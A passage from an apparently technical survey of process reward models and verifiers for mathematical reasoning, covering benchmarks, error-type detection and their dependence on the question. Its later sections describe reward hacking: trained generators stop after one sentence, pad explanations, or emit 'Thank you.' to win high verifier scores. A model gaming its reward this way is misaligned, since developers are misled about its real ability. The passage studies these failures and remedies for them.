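| Verifier | Answering alone | Choosing among candidates | Gain from candidates | Compared with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 points | −7.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 points | +3.1 points |
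| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 points | +2.8 points |

The weakest verifier gained the most from the candidates, but only because they were much better than its own answers. Picking one of the same chains at random would have been more accurate than using its choices. The two strong verifiers beat the vote, and they already had most of their accuracy when they answered without the candidates.

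On another benchmark, TempCompass, the verifier Muse Spark scored 87.2% by choosing among the eight candidates, eight points more than majority voting. It scored about a point higher when it answered the questions directly. The apparent success of selection came from the verifier's ability to solve the questions, and generating the candidates wasted computation.

Generative verifiers in mathematics could benefit in the same way, since Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues found that models asked to check a solution sometimes solve the problem instead. A fair test would therefore also measure how many of the problems the verifier solves on its own.

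## Which errors verifiers detect

A verifier can do well at best-of-N selection without finding errors, because selection is scored only on the final answer. To measure error detection directly, researchers compare the verifier's judgement of each step with a label marking that step correct or incorrect.

### Selecting well without finding mistakes

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen PRMs on choosing among eight solutions to a problem and on judging individual steps. The solutions in the selection test were written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview for problems from four benchmarks, and the PRMs' average accuracies ranged only from 82.6% to 84.4%. Their scores for judging steps varied far more, from 47.0 to 68.2, while people scored 83.8. Math-Shepherd had the lowest step score, but its selection accuracy of 83.8% was slightly higher than the 83.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B,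 which had the second-highest step score.

The researchers compared the two rankings using Somers' D, the share of verifier pairs that both tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.28 for all thirteen PRMs, a weak relationship, and −0.05 for seven of them on two competition-level benchmarks, which is practically none. The best-of-8 results are so close together that chance could account for much of their order, which is also a reason not to use them to judge detection.

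Some reasoning chains reach the right answer through faulty steps. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 1,700 solutions with correct final answers, all written by open Qwen and Llama models. The share with at least one incorrect step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, a verifier that always picked a right answer could still return an unsound solution about half the time.

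### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, 400 for GSM8K problems and 1,000 for problems from each of the other three sets. Twelve models wrote the solutions, and half the solutions in each set have the right final answer. Because models divide their text into steps differently, Zheng and colleagues had a language model change the paragraph breaks so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning.

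Each solution then went to three annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training, who looked for the first incorrect step. If they disagreed, up to two more joined. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same result and discarded about 30%, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest cases. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8%.

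If $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which a verifier names exactly the right step, and $b$ the share of sound solutions that it accepts, its score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A verifier that accepts everything has $a = 0$ and scores 0. To pass, a verifier must locate the first error exactly. In chain C, whose first error is at step 2, a verifier that accepts step 2 and rejects step 3 fails, even though it detected a problem in the chain.

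The table shows $a$ and $b$ for the easiest and hardest sets, then the average score across all four sets. The first three verifiers are PRMs that output a number for each step. GPRM-14B is a trained generative verifier from November 2026, and the last three are prompted general-purpose models.

| Verifier | GSM8K, error located | GSM8K, sound accepted | Omni-MATH, error located | Omni-MATH, sound accepted | Average score |
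|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 32.4% | 91.7% | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8% | 82.9% | 14.0% | 41.9% | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
| GPRM-14B | 62.3% | 93.4% | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 95.3% | 55.7% | 68.0% | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |

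The three older PRMs found far fewer errors in olympiad-level solutions than in grade-school ones. Skywork's PRM also rejected most of the sound olympiad-level solutions. A badly chosen threshold explains little of this. Zheng and colleagues had set Skywork's threshold using GSM8K, but switching to the best possible threshold for Omni-MATH raised its combined score there only from 21.0 to 23.1. The PRM trained on human labels did best on the harder problems. The researchers suspect that the weaknesses of rollout labels described earlier limit other PRMs.

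Scores also depend on how much computation the verifier uses. QwQ's average of 71.5 comes from a majority vote over eight checks of each solution. With one check and greedy decoding, it averaged 49.1.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained their verifier to read the whole solution, including the steps after the one it is judging. For each step, it writes four checks: whether the step agrees with earlier ones, whether later steps use it properly, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it serves the question. The paper reports a 5.4-point lead over the verifier R-PRM on ProcessBench, but the lead over GenPRM-7B is only 1.5 points. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is also close behind, with an average of 73.5.

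Fan and colleagues' 4B verifier scored higher, at 85.2, and o1-mini had already reached 87.9 in 2024 without any training as a verifier. The general-purpose models in the table all date from 2024, so the strongest current models can probably do better.

### Correct and incorrect steps counted separately

Song and colleagues built PRMBench to record what kind of error each solution contains, which ProcessBench does not do. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include an error of a chosen kind. PRMBench has 6,216 solutions with 83,456 labelled steps. On average, 2.1 of a solution's 13.4 steps are incorrect. Volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and approved just over 92% of the changes, so some labels are probably wrong.

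Unlike ProcessBench, PRMBench counts every step. Its main measure, the PRMScore, combines two $F_1$ scores. The one for incorrect steps is the harmonic mean of the share of incorrect steps that the verifier rejects and the share of its rejections that are right. The other does the same for correct steps and acceptances. The published results correspond to a plain average:

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F_1^{\text{correct}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F_1^{\text{incorrect}}$$

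Because most steps are correct, a verifier that accepted every step would still score about 46.

In June 2026, Agrawal and colleagues listed the accuracies on correct and incorrect steps side by side. The last two columns below apply these accuracies to 100 steps, 16 of them incorrect, which is about the proportion in PRMBench.

| Verifier | Accuracy on correct steps | Accuracy on incorrect steps | PRMScore | Incorrect steps found (of 16) | Correct steps rejected (of 84) |
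|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95% | 31% | 65.5 | 5 | 4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% | 60.0 | 3 | 4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 51% | 64.3 | 8 | 14 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% | 50.5 | 12 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% | 66.8 | 9 | 14 |

The Qwen verifier and GPT-4o differ by only 1.3 points in PRMScore, but they make different errors. The Qwen verifier misses 11 of the 16 incorrect steps, and about half of its rejections are right. GPT-4o misses 7, but most of its rejections are false alarms. A developer who wants to keep flawed solutions out of a training set might prefer GPT-4o. The Qwen verifier would suit a tool that warns readers about individual steps, since readers would ignore a tool that gave too many false warnings.

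Much of the difference between the verifiers is in how readily they reject steps. The separation $d'$, used above to assess PRISM, is about 1.2 for both the Qwen verifier and GPT-4o, 1.0 for ThinkPRM, 0.9 for ReasonEval and 0.7 for GenPRM. GenPRM's accuracy on incorrect steps is therefore high because it rejects steps readily, including nearly half of the correct ones. Its figures are the least certain in the table, because Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report a PRMScore of 67.4 for the same model. The two teams may have run it differently.

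*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark organised by reasoning pattern, confirms that the Qwen verifier is lenient. The verifier accepted 90.8% of the correct steps and flagged 42.9% of the incorrect ones as errors.

GPRM-14B has a PRMScore of 74.6 on PRMBench, compared with 68.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini, the best models in the original tests. Some of this gain may come from training data that resembles the benchmark. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues first trained GPRM on correct solutions into which they had inserted errors, much as Song and colleagues did to build PRMBench. After this stage, the 4B version scored 5.5 points higher than GenPRM-7B on PRMBench but 2.0 points lower on ProcessBench, where the errors are ones that models made themselves.

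GPRM's second training stage used hard examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes verifiers trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison for this reason. But the second stage raised the 4B version's PRMScore by only 1.0, so any overlap between the datasets had a small effect at that stage.

### Detection by type of error

Eight of PRMBench's nine categories cover errors, and the ninth contains only correct alternative solutions. The table gives an example of each kind of error and the share of incorrect steps that three verifiers rejected.

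| Type of error | Example | Qwen PRM 7B | Qwen PRM 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false claim | 0.00125 × 1,000,000 "should be 12500" | 60.5% | 64.1% | 56.5% |
| False or unjustified claim | Adding a 10% fee that the problem does not mention | 43.3% | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Rule from another domain | Replacing $x^3$ with $\sqrt[3]{x}$ | 39.1% | 58.7% | 80.4% |
| Contradiction with an earlier step | Using $x^2 = x - 1$ after establishing $x^2 = x + 1$ | 37.6% | 54.5% | 74.3% |
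| Subtle trap | Applying the mean value theorem to a function with three components | 37.3% | 44.3% | 39.3% |
| Missing condition | Ignoring that $\sqrt{x-3}$ needs $x \ge 3$ | 18.1% | 24.1% | 34.7% |
| Circular reasoning | Assuming the answer is 2 in order to derive it | 16.3% | 22.8% | 66.2% |
| Redundant step | Repeating a division that an earlier step has done | 3.5% | 5.4% | 70.4% |

The Qwen verifiers find confident false claims most often and redundant steps least often. GPT-4o does best on rules from another domain and worst on missing conditions. Arithmetic slips have no separate category, but the example of a confident false claim is one. The correct product is 1,250, and checking such a claim takes one multiplication.

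Missing conditions are hard for all three verifiers, perhaps because a verifier has to notice something that the solution leaves out. In the example, the solution rewrites $(\sqrt{x-3})^2 = 5$ as $|x-3| = 5$ and answers 8 and −2. The later calculations are all right, but −2 is impossible because it would require the square root of a negative number. People did not find such errors unusually hard. Their PRMScores for the eight error types were all between 80.2 and 86.1.

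The example of a subtle trap also looks sound at first. The mean value theorem guarantees that a smooth function's slope equals its average slope over an interval at some point in that interval. For a function with three components, the theorem applies to each component separately, and the points are usually different. The faulty proof assumes that one point works for all three.

Redundant steps are a special case because they are not mistakes, and a PRM trained to count neutral steps as positive learns to accept them. The Qwen verifiers' very low scores on redundant steps are therefore not a defect if the aim is to find invalid reasoning. Song and colleagues suggest training PRMs on fewer neutral-labelled steps so that they accept less redundancy. GPT-4o found 70.4% of the redundant steps but also rejected a third of the correct steps in the same solutions.

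Verifiers can also overrate steps that are true but do not help. In one PRMBench problem, the solution needs the product of two sines, but six steps apply the formula for their sum. The Math-Shepherd verifier scored each of these steps between 72 and 79 out of 100, but gave only 36 to the later step that states the correct final value, 1/8.

The position of errors in PRMBench makes the comparison between types less certain. Song and colleagues found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B detect later errors better than earlier ones. On average, the first error comes at step 11.4 for confident false claims, step 6.2 for missing conditions and step 4.9 for circular reasoning. Position may therefore partly explain which types the Qwen verifiers find most and least easily. *Socratic-PRMBench* likewise reports that the Qwen PRM and the reasoning model o3-mini tend to flag early errors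 too late, possibly because an early mistake becomes noticeable only when later steps build on it.

The other problem is that GPT-4o's rewriting can leave clues that a step is wrong. In the published example of a contradiction, the faulty step begins with the words "Incorrectly substitute". In the example of a confident false claim, the faulty step comes after the solution gives its final answer. A verifier could reject both steps from these clues alone, so verifiers may detect natural errors of the same types less often.

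GPRM-14B detects redundant steps much better than the 7B Qwen verifier, with a PRMScore of 69.5 against 49.0. It scores lowest on circular reasoning (64.8) and missing conditions (65.9), and its highest score on an error type is for confident false claims (82.6). Newer training has therefore reduced the differences between error types but has not removed them.

### Long traces with abandoned attempts

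Reasoning models often write long traces that include failed attempts and corrections. Suppose a model solving the pencil problem writes "Before the sale the shop has 24 + 4 = 28", then "Wait, the delivery came after the sale", and then solves the problem correctly. A PRM score of 0.05 for the first of these steps is accurate. But if the program ranks chains by their lowest step score, the corrected chain also gets 0.05, no better than a chain that never corrects the mistake.

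In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs on the outputs of seven language models. The PRMs improved results for instruction-tuned math models, but they did not help reasoning models and sometimes made their results worse.

To find the cause, the researchers applied linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal signals as input, to the verifiers. They found that the patterns behind the predicted rewards differ between reasoning models' outputs and ordinary solutions. They also trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal signals as a combination of a few features from a large set, making it possible to examine which text activates each feature. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting such as whitespace, punctuation and special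 characters rather than to mathematical content.

They argue that reasoning models comment on their own thinking in ways not found in standard mathematical solutions, so a verifier that relies on surface patterns scores them unreliably. This is plausible, but the 80% figure is a share of features and does not measure how much they influence the score. Some sensitivity to formatting is also useful, since a PRM has to recognise where each step ends.

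Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested how well their verifier located the first error in a chain. Without access to later steps, it was correct in 49.2% of cases, flagged the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With the later steps, it flagged the wrong step in only 15.7% of cases, largely because it no longer flagged self-corrected detours as the first error. Finished chains already contain these later steps, but a step-by-step search must first complete each candidate, which takes extra computation.

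In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (November 2026), Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues compared several ways to choose among long reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generated five traces for each of 600 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average trace | 43.2% |
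| PRM (Mistral-7B) | 47.1% |
| ORM (Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B) | 50.8% |
| Graph of the trace's structure | 54.5% |
| Graph and token probabilities | 56.1% |
| Perfect choice | 68.3% |

The ORM beat the PRM by 3.7 points, or about 22 questions. The two verifiers differ in base model and training data as well as in scoring method, so this result does not show that ORMs are generally better on long traces.

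In the best single method, a language model marked which steps of each trace depend on which earlier ones, and a small network predicted from this graph, without the text, whether the final answer was right. When Banfi and colleagues trained a similar network to find wrong steps from the same kind of graph, it identified only 7.9% of the steps with clear errors. Such graphs are therefore useful for choosing an answer but give almost no information about which step is wrong.

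### New generators, subjects and tasks

A verifier may also have to rank ordinary solutions from a generator it was not trained on. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) took verifiers trained on solutions from a Mistral model and tested them on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The ORMs' performance dropped, while the paper's proposed PRM still improved accuracy, though by less than before. However, the ORM did better in the MMLU-Pro comparison, so neither kind of verifier is consistently more robust.

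For other subjects, Song and colleagues built similar tests from 5,504 solutions in physics, chemistry and biology. The table shows PRMScores for five PRMs.

| Verifier | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 66.9 | 66.3 | 65.8 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 45.5 |
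| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 53.1 |

Four of the five verifiers in the table scored higher in all three sciences than in mathematics, although the average over all the PRMs that Song and colleagues tested was about two points lower in science, and they conclude that PRMs do worse there. The scores are not directly comparable, because more than a third of the steps in the science tests are incorrect, compared with about a sixth in mathematics. When errors are more common, a larger share of a verifier's rejections are right, which raises its score even if it judges steps no better. The more reliable finding is that the Qwen verifiers remain among the best outside mathematics.

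The science tests use inserted errors too, so they do not measure how well verifiers find the mistakes that models naturally make in those subjects. PRMBench is in English, so its results may not apply to other languages.

Records from AI agents are a more demanding test because they contain actions as well as reasoning. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested GPRM on Agent Error Bench, where the task is to find the first step at which an agent went wrong in a simulated household, an online shop or a set of general assistant tasks. Although GPRM-14B was trained only on mathematics, it located 54.0% of the errors, compared with 45.0% for AgentDebug, a method based on GPT-4.1 and designed for this task, and 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt.

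## Fluent but incorrect chains that score well

Chain C from the pencil problem reads well and its arithmetic is right (3 × 8 = 24, 24 + 4 = 28, 28 ÷ 2 = 14), but it puts the delivery before the sale. It would correctly solve a slightly different problem, so only comparing it with the question reveals the mistake. Verifiers often overrate chains like this one. Overrating them does more harm in training than in selection, because a generator rewarded for such chains can learn to write them all the time.

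### How the preference arises

The training labels are part of the cause. A chain that reaches the right answer by luck is labeled correct, so an outcome-trained verifier learns to give high scores to features that lucky chains share with sound ones, which may be little more than a tidy layout and a confident tone.

If the incorrect examples differ from the correct ones in style, a verifier can also tell them apart without following the reasoning. *RRM* (2024), a paper on reward models for human preferences, notes that if 80% of the preferred responses are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. Training cannot distinguish this shortcut from real judgement when both fit the labels equally well.

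A verifier can also check coherence more easily than truth. Chain D gives the number of pencils as 24 and then gives half of them as 8 in the next line, so a verifier can catch the error by comparing the two lines. Chain C is internally consistent, so to reject it, a verifier has to work out the order of events from the question. Ordinary training data gives the verifier few examples to learn this from, because the generator writes each chain for the question it is paired with, and few chains make sense but answer a different question.

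### Removing or changing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much verifiers' scores depend on the question. They removed or altered parts of the input to two PRMs from the Skywork series and to an ORM and a PRM based on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the question changed the scores least. Pairing a chain with another problem's question changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question had the largest effect of the three, especially on GSM8K. Removing every step and leaving only the final answer also changed the scores greatly, so the scores do depend on the steps.

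The table shows how best-of-N accuracy changed, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork verifiers chose among 16 chains from a 7B Qwen model, and the Llama verifiers chose among eight from a 1B Llama model. The averages were calculated from the paper's results for each benchmark and differ from its printed averages in two places.

| What the verifier read | Skywork PRM 1.5B | Skywork PRM 7B | Llama ORM | Llama PRM |
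|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one chain, no selection) | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and whole chain | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Whole chain without the question | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the chain | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the chain | 64.6% | 65.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Whole chain with the wrong question | 65.4% | 64.5% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

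Xu and colleagues conclude that verifiers score whether a chain is consistent rather than whether it solves the problem. The third row partly supports this, since selection still works without the question. But the Llama ORM's gain over a single chain shrinks from about 10 points to 7, which is more than the "minor" loss the paper describes. The Skywork verifiers gain only 2 to 3 points even with the question, so their columns provide little evidence either way.

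A chain also repeats much of its question. A reader can reconstruct most of the pencil problem from "3 × 8 = 24 pencils at the start" and the steps that follow, so a verifier can check some of the reasoning without seeing the question.

The last row is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. An ideal verifier given the wrong question would reject every candidate, so its choice among them would be no better than chance. The Llama verifiers come close to this, with about the accuracy of a single chain. A verifier that ignored the question would have done equally well with the right or wrong one. The large effect of altered numbers also suggests that verifiers use the question, because a chain that uses the old numbers no longer answers it. But the researchers measured only the size of each score change, so their figures do not show whether the scores went down.

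### Rephrased chains and corrupted ones

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did record the direction of score changes. In March 2026 they published a set of altered ProcessBench solutions, in which some edits preserve the meaning and others should make a verifier reject the solution. GPT-4o made and checked the edits, and people inspected the cases where a score changed by more than 0.5. The table gives the mean change in score, on a 0–1 scale, for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a 7B Skywork PRM.

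| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Chain made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Chain made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Statements reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers altered in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the chain | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

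Edits that preserve the meaning hardly changed either verifier's score, but responses to the other edits were uneven. The Qwen PRM reacted strongly to unfounded assumptions, though its score changes fell into two groups, with many scores dropping by a full point and a substantial number barely changing. The Skywork PRM mostly did not penalize these assumptions.

Some of this difference comes from what the verifiers predict. The Qwen PRM predicts which step is the first wrong one, whereas the Skywork PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. In the paper's example of an added assumption, the chain states that two numbers are both greater than 20 and then continues the same calculation. This flaw in the argument need not affect the answer, so a verifier that predicts success would be expected to lower its score little, if at all.

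The paper's figures for replaced questions fit poorly with its text. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, with score changes peaking at about −0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly misses it. But the table shows a larger drop for the Qwen PRM, and the Skywork PRM's mean change of −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, cannot come from changes that mostly lie near −0.8. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, this test cannot show which verifier better detects when a chain answers the wrong question.

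Tiwari and colleagues also found that adding specially chosen text could raise the scores of faulty chains, though some verifiers were much more vulnerable than others.

### Whether PRMs are fluency detectors

The paper concludes that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers", but its measurements do not support so strong a claim. The PRMs were insensitive to rephrasing, which is desirable because a correct argument stays correct in other words. If they responded mainly to style, their scores should have changed when the style did. This evidence is also limited, since GPT-4o's rewritten chains were presumably as fluent as the originals and nobody tested clumsy prose.

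The altered numbers are better evidence against the claim. Tiwari and colleagues changed "3 miles" to "8 miles" in the question but left the chain, and therefore its fluency, unchanged. The scores still fell by 0.85 and 0.45 on average, so both verifiers must have compared the chain with the question in some way. The comparison may have been shallow, because detecting that a 3 in the chain has no counterpart in the question requires no arithmetic or understanding of the problem.

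More of the evidence fits the view that these PRMs check surface consistency, such as whether numbers match, which is easy for them, but often miss errors that require working out what the steps imply. On PRMBench, the same Qwen PRM failed to detect most missing conditions and circular arguments, which can be fully consistent with the surrounding steps.

### Training a generator on the scores

A verifier with these gaps can still be useful for choosing among ordinary chains. Tiwari and colleagues tested what happens under reinforcement learning, with a PRM's score as the reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also uses. For each question, the generator writes a group of chains, and the program turns each chain's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

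$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{SD}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group, and $\mathrm{SD}$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes chains with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The generator was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the problems came from the 2024 AIME. When a 1.5B Skywork PRM supplied the rewards, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to stop after writing a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

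A chain that stops after a correct opening sentence contains no mistakes, so a verifier that checks only for mistakes will not penalize it. Ordinary generators rarely stop there, so best-of-N tests would not reveal the problem. Giving no reward to chains without a final answer would block this exploit.

The Skywork run produced long, elaborate solutions instead. To measure how much of the higher reward came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained generator's chains for 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The paper attributes the other 57% to content, but that does not mean the reasoning improved, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero.

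Rephrasing ordinary chains lowered their scores from the 7B Skywork PRM by only 0.02. Rephrasing chains from a generator trained to score well on the 1.5B version lowered their scores by 0.17. The verifiers differ in size, but the contrast suggests that a verifier can look insensitive to style on ordinary text and still have stylistic weaknesses that a generator will learn to exploit.

The conditions of this experiment were close to the worst possible. A 1.5B model can barely solve AIME problems, so almost every group consisted entirely of wrong chains, and the only differences in reward came from the verifier's errors. GRPO then magnifies those differences. Suppose all eight chains in a group are wrong, seven score 0.1, and one with a more impressive style scores 0.3. That chain gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct chain would get if it scored 1 and the other seven scored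 0.

*Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write GPU code, describes the same mechanism and reports that reward hacking typically emerges when a task is too hard for the model. Switching from a 7B to a 32B model helped, but the stronger model still found shortcuts. The result with the 1.5B generator is therefore good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but poor evidence of how quickly a capable generator would exploit them.

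### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, because automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labelling does not scale. Third, the paper reports that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the process. The paper acknowledges that PRMs are good at reranking a generator's responses and guiding a search.

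For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek rewarded only correct final answers, judged by fixed rules or by running code, and adherence to a required format. Trained this way, without a learned verifier, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. The paper gives no measurements from its attempt to use a process reward model (PRM), so it is hard to tell how much a better PRM would have changed the decision not to use one.

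The developers did use learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety, where no answer key exists. They included preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeekMath-V2 later trained a proof generator on a learned verifier's scores.

### Over-generous and over-strict verifiers

Two verifiers that make the same number of errors can do very different amounts of harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this with a task in which a set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the request's target. A language model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. A program can compute the correct reward exactly by checking all 124,416 combinations of feature values to find which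 features mattered.

The researchers then replaced this exact verifier with flawed ones and trained a 4B model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every explanation, but its scores did not affect training. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table shows two results, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier used in training | Type of error | True score after training |
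|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards any set of features sufficient for the decision | Over-generous | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards covering the true reasons, ignores extra ones | Over-generous | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | Over-strict on average | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | Over-strict on average | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | Over-strict on average | 0.641 |
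| Language-model judge | Slightly over-strict | 0.865 |

The generators exploited both over-generous verifiers by padding their explanations with irrelevant features. If three features determine a decision, an explanation that cites those three and five others still gets full marks from a verifier that does not penalise irrelevant reasons. In the first run with the verifier that rewarded any sufficient set of features, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

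The over-strict verifiers led to no such exploit. They sometimes withheld reward from good explanations, which wasted part of the training, an effect the paper calls dilution. With 30% noise, the true score still ended as low as it did with the hacked verifiers. A developer would at least have had some warning, because the noisy verifiers gave scores below the true ones.

To compare the two types, the researchers related the loss in true score to how badly each verifier ranked explanations:

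$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the explanations in a group get different scores. When all the scores in a group are the same, the generator learns nothing from that step. The factor $\beta$ was 1.81 for over-generous verifiers and 0.77 for over-strict ones, so the same amount of misranking did about 2.3 times as much harm when the verifier was too generous.

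When the researchers repeated the work with different software and hardware, over-generous verifiers again did more harm per unit of misranking, but both values of $\beta$ were much smaller. The verifier that rewarded any sufficient set caused a loss of between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten new runs, compared with about 0.2 originally. The researchers could not explain the difference. Apart from the language-model judge, the verifiers were hand-built rules, and the task was not mathematics. They also cite work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on GSM8K, where random false negatives did more damage than random false positives. An over-generous verifier seems especially dangerous when its errors follow a pattern that the generator can reproduce.

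This gives some support to methods such as PRISM, which lowers the false-positive rate but also rejects more correct steps. It does not justify making a verifier as strict as possible.

### Crediting a chain by its worst step

One remedy leaves the verifier alone and changes how its scores become rewards. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify this sum as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a chain of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

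$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

Suppose that a generator writes chain C with an introductory remark, and that the PRM's scores can be negative:

| Step | Score | Credit by summing | Credit by the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let us think about what happens to the pencils" | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| 3 × 8 = 24 pencils at the start | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
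| Before the sale the shop has 24 + 4 = 28 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| It sells half, so 28 ÷ 2 = 14 remain | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Summing step scores rewards an empty remark even when the chain fails, and it would reward several such remarks even more. Assigning credit by the worst step discourages all the steps that led up to the mistake, and adding steps cannot raise the credit.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the rewards for the reasoning steps, training collapsed at training step 25, as the generator learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving anything. By training step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. When they instead assigned credit by the worst reasoning step, training stayed stable for more than 200 training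 steps and raised the average to 49.3%.

Crediting by the worst step delays reward hacking but does not prevent it. At step 270 the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and this happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The generators had begun to write replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from only the text up to that point, so the score does not reflect whether a solution follows. The Qwen PRM run in *Reward Under Attack* ended similarly.

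### Adding some answer checks

Cheng and colleagues got better results by also checking final answers for a tenth of the training problems. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks. Each figure comes from the best version saved during training, so later collapses do not affect it.

| Generator | Before training | PRM scores only | Answer checks only | PRM scores, with answer checks for 10% of problems |
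|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

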